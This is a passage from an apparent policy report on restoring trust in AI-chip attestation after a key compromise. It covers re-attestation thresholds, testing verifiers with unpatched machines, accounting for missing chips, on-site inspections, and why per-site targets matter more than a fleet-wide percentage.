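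Chips whose board maker has no fix by then would stay suspended, or run under the stricter rules for machines that no update can repair. Operators may challenge either measure in court. DigiCert's terms let it revoke certificates without notice, but that didn't prevent the court order.

### When recovery is finished

The regulator can rely on chip reports again once enough chips have re-attested under new keys, verifiers refuse the old versions, operators have explained every missing chip, and inspectors have checked a sample in person.

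The share of chips that have re-attested depends on which chips the regulator includes in the total. Estonia renewed 65% of the suspended cards but 95% of those in electronic use. The higher figure was a fair measure there because an unused card with a revoked certificate can't do much harm online. But a chip that sends no reports can still train a model, so the regulator should calculate the share from the full register of chips. An operator then can't improve its score by calling missing chips inactive.

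The regulator could test whether verifiers reject old versions by keeping a few machines unpatched and submitting their reports. A verifier that accepts one of these reports probably has an outdated version table or an exemption that should have ended.

For each missing chip, the operator should be able to show the broken part or a record from someone else, such as a recycler or buyer. False claims of breakage would be hard to spot among 25,000 genuine failures, so technicians who don't work for the operator should confirm some of the repairs.

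The inspectors should sample chips that passed as well as chips that didn't, to confirm that both groups are at the sites listed on the register.

Even 99% is not reassuring by itself. In a fleet of 5 million, the missing 1% is 50,000 chips. If the fleet is spread equally over 100 sites, those could be 500 chips at each site or every chip at one site.

| | Missing chips spread evenly | Missing chips in one place |
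|---|---|---|
| Share re-attested across the fleet | 99% | 99% |
| Missing at each site | 500 of 50,000 | All 50,000 at one site, none at the other 99 |
| Likely explanations | Failed updates, breakages and poor records | A site that refuses to update, or chips that someone has diverted together |
| Chance that visits to 10 random sites find a gap | Close to 100%, with a sample of 300 chips at each | 10% |

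If each missing chip is equivalent to an H100, one operator with all 50,000 would have about 67 times the computing power at which the US remote-access rule starts to require a licence.

Outside estimates are too imprecise to reveal a gap of 50,000 chips. Epoch AI's sales estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about two, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of around 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind alone.

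The regulator should therefore set the target for each site and each owner separately. It should also group the missing chips by reseller and delivery batch, since chips registered at dozens of addresses may all have passed through the same company. A site that sends no new reports needs an immediate visit, even if the fleet's average looks good.
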